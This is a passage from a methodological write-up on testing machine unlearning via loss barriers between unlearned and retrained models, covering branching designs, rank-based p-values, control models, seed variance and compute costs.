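Varying the amount of residual knowledge would also help. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) trained pairs of language models with 1 or 8 billion parameters, one on ordinary text and the other on the same text with extra passages inserted. Each passage was randomly assigned a number of repetitions, from zero to 256. If a barrier reflects memory of the inserted text, it should be larger for a model trained on passages repeated 256 times than for one trained on passages that appeared once. Testing this would require a separate model for each number of repetitions, because each Hubble model trained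 with inserted passages saw a mixture of repetition counts.

### Branching just before the forget data

Sharing most of the training between the original and retrained models avoids most of the randomness that creates barriers. In the cleanest design, the researcher trains one network on retain data alone until late in the run, then makes several copies. One copy continues training on a mixture of retain and forget data and becomes the original model. The others continue on retain data only, each in a different random order, and become the retrained models.

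The twins are exact retrained models because training uses no forget data before the branch. Retraining from the beginning with the same seed would reproduce the shared part of the run exactly. Whenever the original trains on a forget example, a twin should train on a retain example instead, so that all the copies take the same number of steps at the same learning rates. Wei and colleagues matched their pairs similarly, by inserting the extra passages into a training sequence that otherwise stayed almost the same.

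Frankle and colleagues copied ResNet-20s partway through training and found that the copies stayed linearly connected if they separated after the first 3% of training. Copies that separate much later should therefore have almost no barrier between them, so a small barrier between a copy and the unlearned model would be noticeable. The copies' neurons should also still be in the same order, though running the alignment is a worthwhile check.

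This design has two weaknesses. First, copies that separate very late may stay in the near-linear region, where even a model that remembers the forget set may have no barrier. The positive control would reveal this. Second, the forget data come last in training, and forgetting was slowest for such data in the language-model experiments. A method that fails here might succeed on data from early in training, and the barrier could differ too. Wei and colleagues also found that models can forget inserted text without unlearning once they stop seeing it, so branching earlier would leave less for the unlearning method to remove. Repeating the experiment with several branching points would show how much the result depends on timing.

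### A worked example with twenty models

Suppose, hypothetically, that a researcher has 19 retrained models and one unlearned model. Let B_ij be the barrier between models i and j on the retain set, after alignment. Each model's score is its mean barrier to the other 19:

score of model i = (1/19) × sum of B_ij over all other models j.

This takes 190 lines, one for each pair of the 20 models. Each model's score is its average barrier to the other 19, so a retrained model's score includes its barrier to the unlearned model, but this changes the score very little. For example, a retrained model with an average barrier of 2.0 to the other 18 retrained models and a barrier of 3.0 to the unlearned model scores (18 × 2.0 + 3.0)/19 ≈ 2.05.

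If unlearning had worked perfectly, the unlearned model would be one more draw from the same distribution as the retrained models. This is the formal definition of unlearning with both tolerances set to zero. Each of the 20 models would then have the same chance of getting the highest score, so

p = (1 + number of retrained models that score at least as high) / 20.

Suppose the retrained models score between 1.8 and 2.3. An unlearned model that scores 2.1 falls in the middle of that range, so its barriers give no evidence that it differs from a retrained model, even though 2.1 might look alarming without the baseline. An unlearned model that scores 3.0 ranks first, with p = 1/20. That is evidence that it differs from the retrained models, but not yet that it retains knowledge, since damage from the unlearning method could also raise the score.

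The sham and positive controls help separate these explanations. Each control in turn replaces the unlearned model in the set of 20. The other 19 should not include the retrained model used to make the sham control, because the sham control may still be close to that model and score too low. The table gives four hypothetical outcomes.

| Unlearned | Sham control | Positive control | Interpretation |
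|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.1 | The test cannot detect this kind of residual knowledge |
| 2.1 | 2.0 | 3.2 | No sign of the kind of knowledge that the positive control has |
| 3.0 | 2.9 | 3.2 | The unlearning method itself can explain the barrier |
| 3.0 | 2.0 | 3.2 | The barrier depends on having trained on the forget set |

Even the last outcome does not prove that knowledge remains. The unlearning method may have had to change the original model more than the sham model, because there was more to remove, and the larger change could have created the barrier. If the unlearned model also relearns the forget set faster than the retrained and sham models while keeping its other abilities, residual knowledge becomes the best explanation.

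#### How many retrained models are enough

With N retrained models and one unlearned model, the smallest possible p is 1/(N + 1). Ten retrained models can't give a p below 1/11, or about 0.09. A score of 2.4 and a score of 30 would have the same p if both ranked first. Reaching 0.01 takes 99 retrained models. Testing the retain and forget curves separately with an overall error rate of 5% takes 39, because each test must be able to reach 0.025.

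Resampling doesn't remove this limit. Yong and colleagues drew 10,000 resamples, and SCRUB's CKA on the forget set was outside the range in all of them, but those resamples contain only ten different models. The 100% rate shows that the verdict doesn't depend on a few unusual retrained models, but it is not equivalent to a p-value of 1 in 10,000.

Comparing the unlearned model's 19 barriers with the 171 barriers among the retrained models as if they were 190 independent measurements would also be a mistake, because one unusual retrained model affects 19 of them.

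### More than one original model

One unlearned model may not be typical of its method. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, trained 75 original image classifiers for each task and ran each unlearning method ten times on every one. They found that the result often depends more on the original model than on the randomness of the unlearning run. If σ²_train is the variance due to the original model and σ²_unlearn the variance due to the run, then the average over I original models with J runs each has variance

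(1/I) × (σ²_train + σ²_unlearn / J).

Extra unlearning runs on the same original model reduce the variance due to the runs but not the variance between original models. UNSIR is an unlearning method that damages the forgotten class with artificial noise and then repairs the network. For its forget accuracy, the variance averaged 38.6 between original models and 22.9 between unlearning runs. The mean of ten runs on a single original model therefore has a standard deviation of about 6.4 percentage points. Two runs on each of five original models also produce ten unlearned models, but the standard deviation of the mean falls to 3.2.

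SSD gives an even clearer reason to vary the original model. After Lanyon and colleagues corrected a fault in its code, SSD was deterministic, so repeating it on the same original model always gives the same result. Across different original models, its forget accuracy had a standard deviation of roughly 21 points. Nobody has measured how much loss barriers vary across original models, but a barrier from a single one could be just as unrepresentative.

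Using several originals can also reduce the number of training runs the ranking test needs. Suppose a researcher trains ten retrained models and five originals, all with different seeds, and unlearns each original once. There are 3,003 ways to choose five of the 15 retrained and unlearned models, so if the five unlearned models have the highest scores, p is 1/3,003. This takes 15 training runs instead of the 20 in the earlier example and gives much stronger evidence. The five unlearned models must come from separate originals, because models made from the same original are likely to resemble each other whether or not unlearning worked.

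### What the controls cost

Retraining small networks repeatedly takes modest compute. Yong and colleagues' ten retrained models took just under an hour on one A100 graphics processor, so 19 would take less than two. Fine-tuning a 1-billion-parameter language model on TOFU took Lanyon and colleagues about ten minutes, so 19 retrained models would take about three hours. Measuring the barriers adds more compute, since 190 lines with 25 points each require 4,750 mixed networks. Each has to run on the retain, forget and test examples, although a sample of each set would usually be enough.

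Pretraining takes far more compute. *PolyPythias* (2025) needed 45 extra pretraining runs to provide ten random seeds at each of five model sizes. If those ten models served as the retrained baseline, the smallest possible p-value at each size would still be 1/11. The *Hubble* pairs have closely matched training data but only one ordinary model for each combination of size and training length. The ranking test is impossible with a single retrained model, because there is only one barrier, between that model and the unlearned one, and so both get the same score.

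Branching saves compute in proportion to how late in training the forget data first appear. O'Brien and colleagues trained each model on 500 billion tokens of general text and then on 50 billion tokens of more selected material. If the forget data appeared only in the final phase, each retrained twin would need 50 billion tokens of training instead of 550 billion, and nineteen twins would take about as much compute as 1.7 full training runs. But this works only for data that the developer has deliberately held back until the end, and most removal requests concern data already spread through the training run.

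For existing large models, Yong and colleagues suggest restricting the comparison to data used in fine-tuning, as TOFU does. This leaves out anything learned in pretraining. *Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence* (2026) proposes a test of privacy-oriented unlearning that needs no retrained model, unlike this barrier test.
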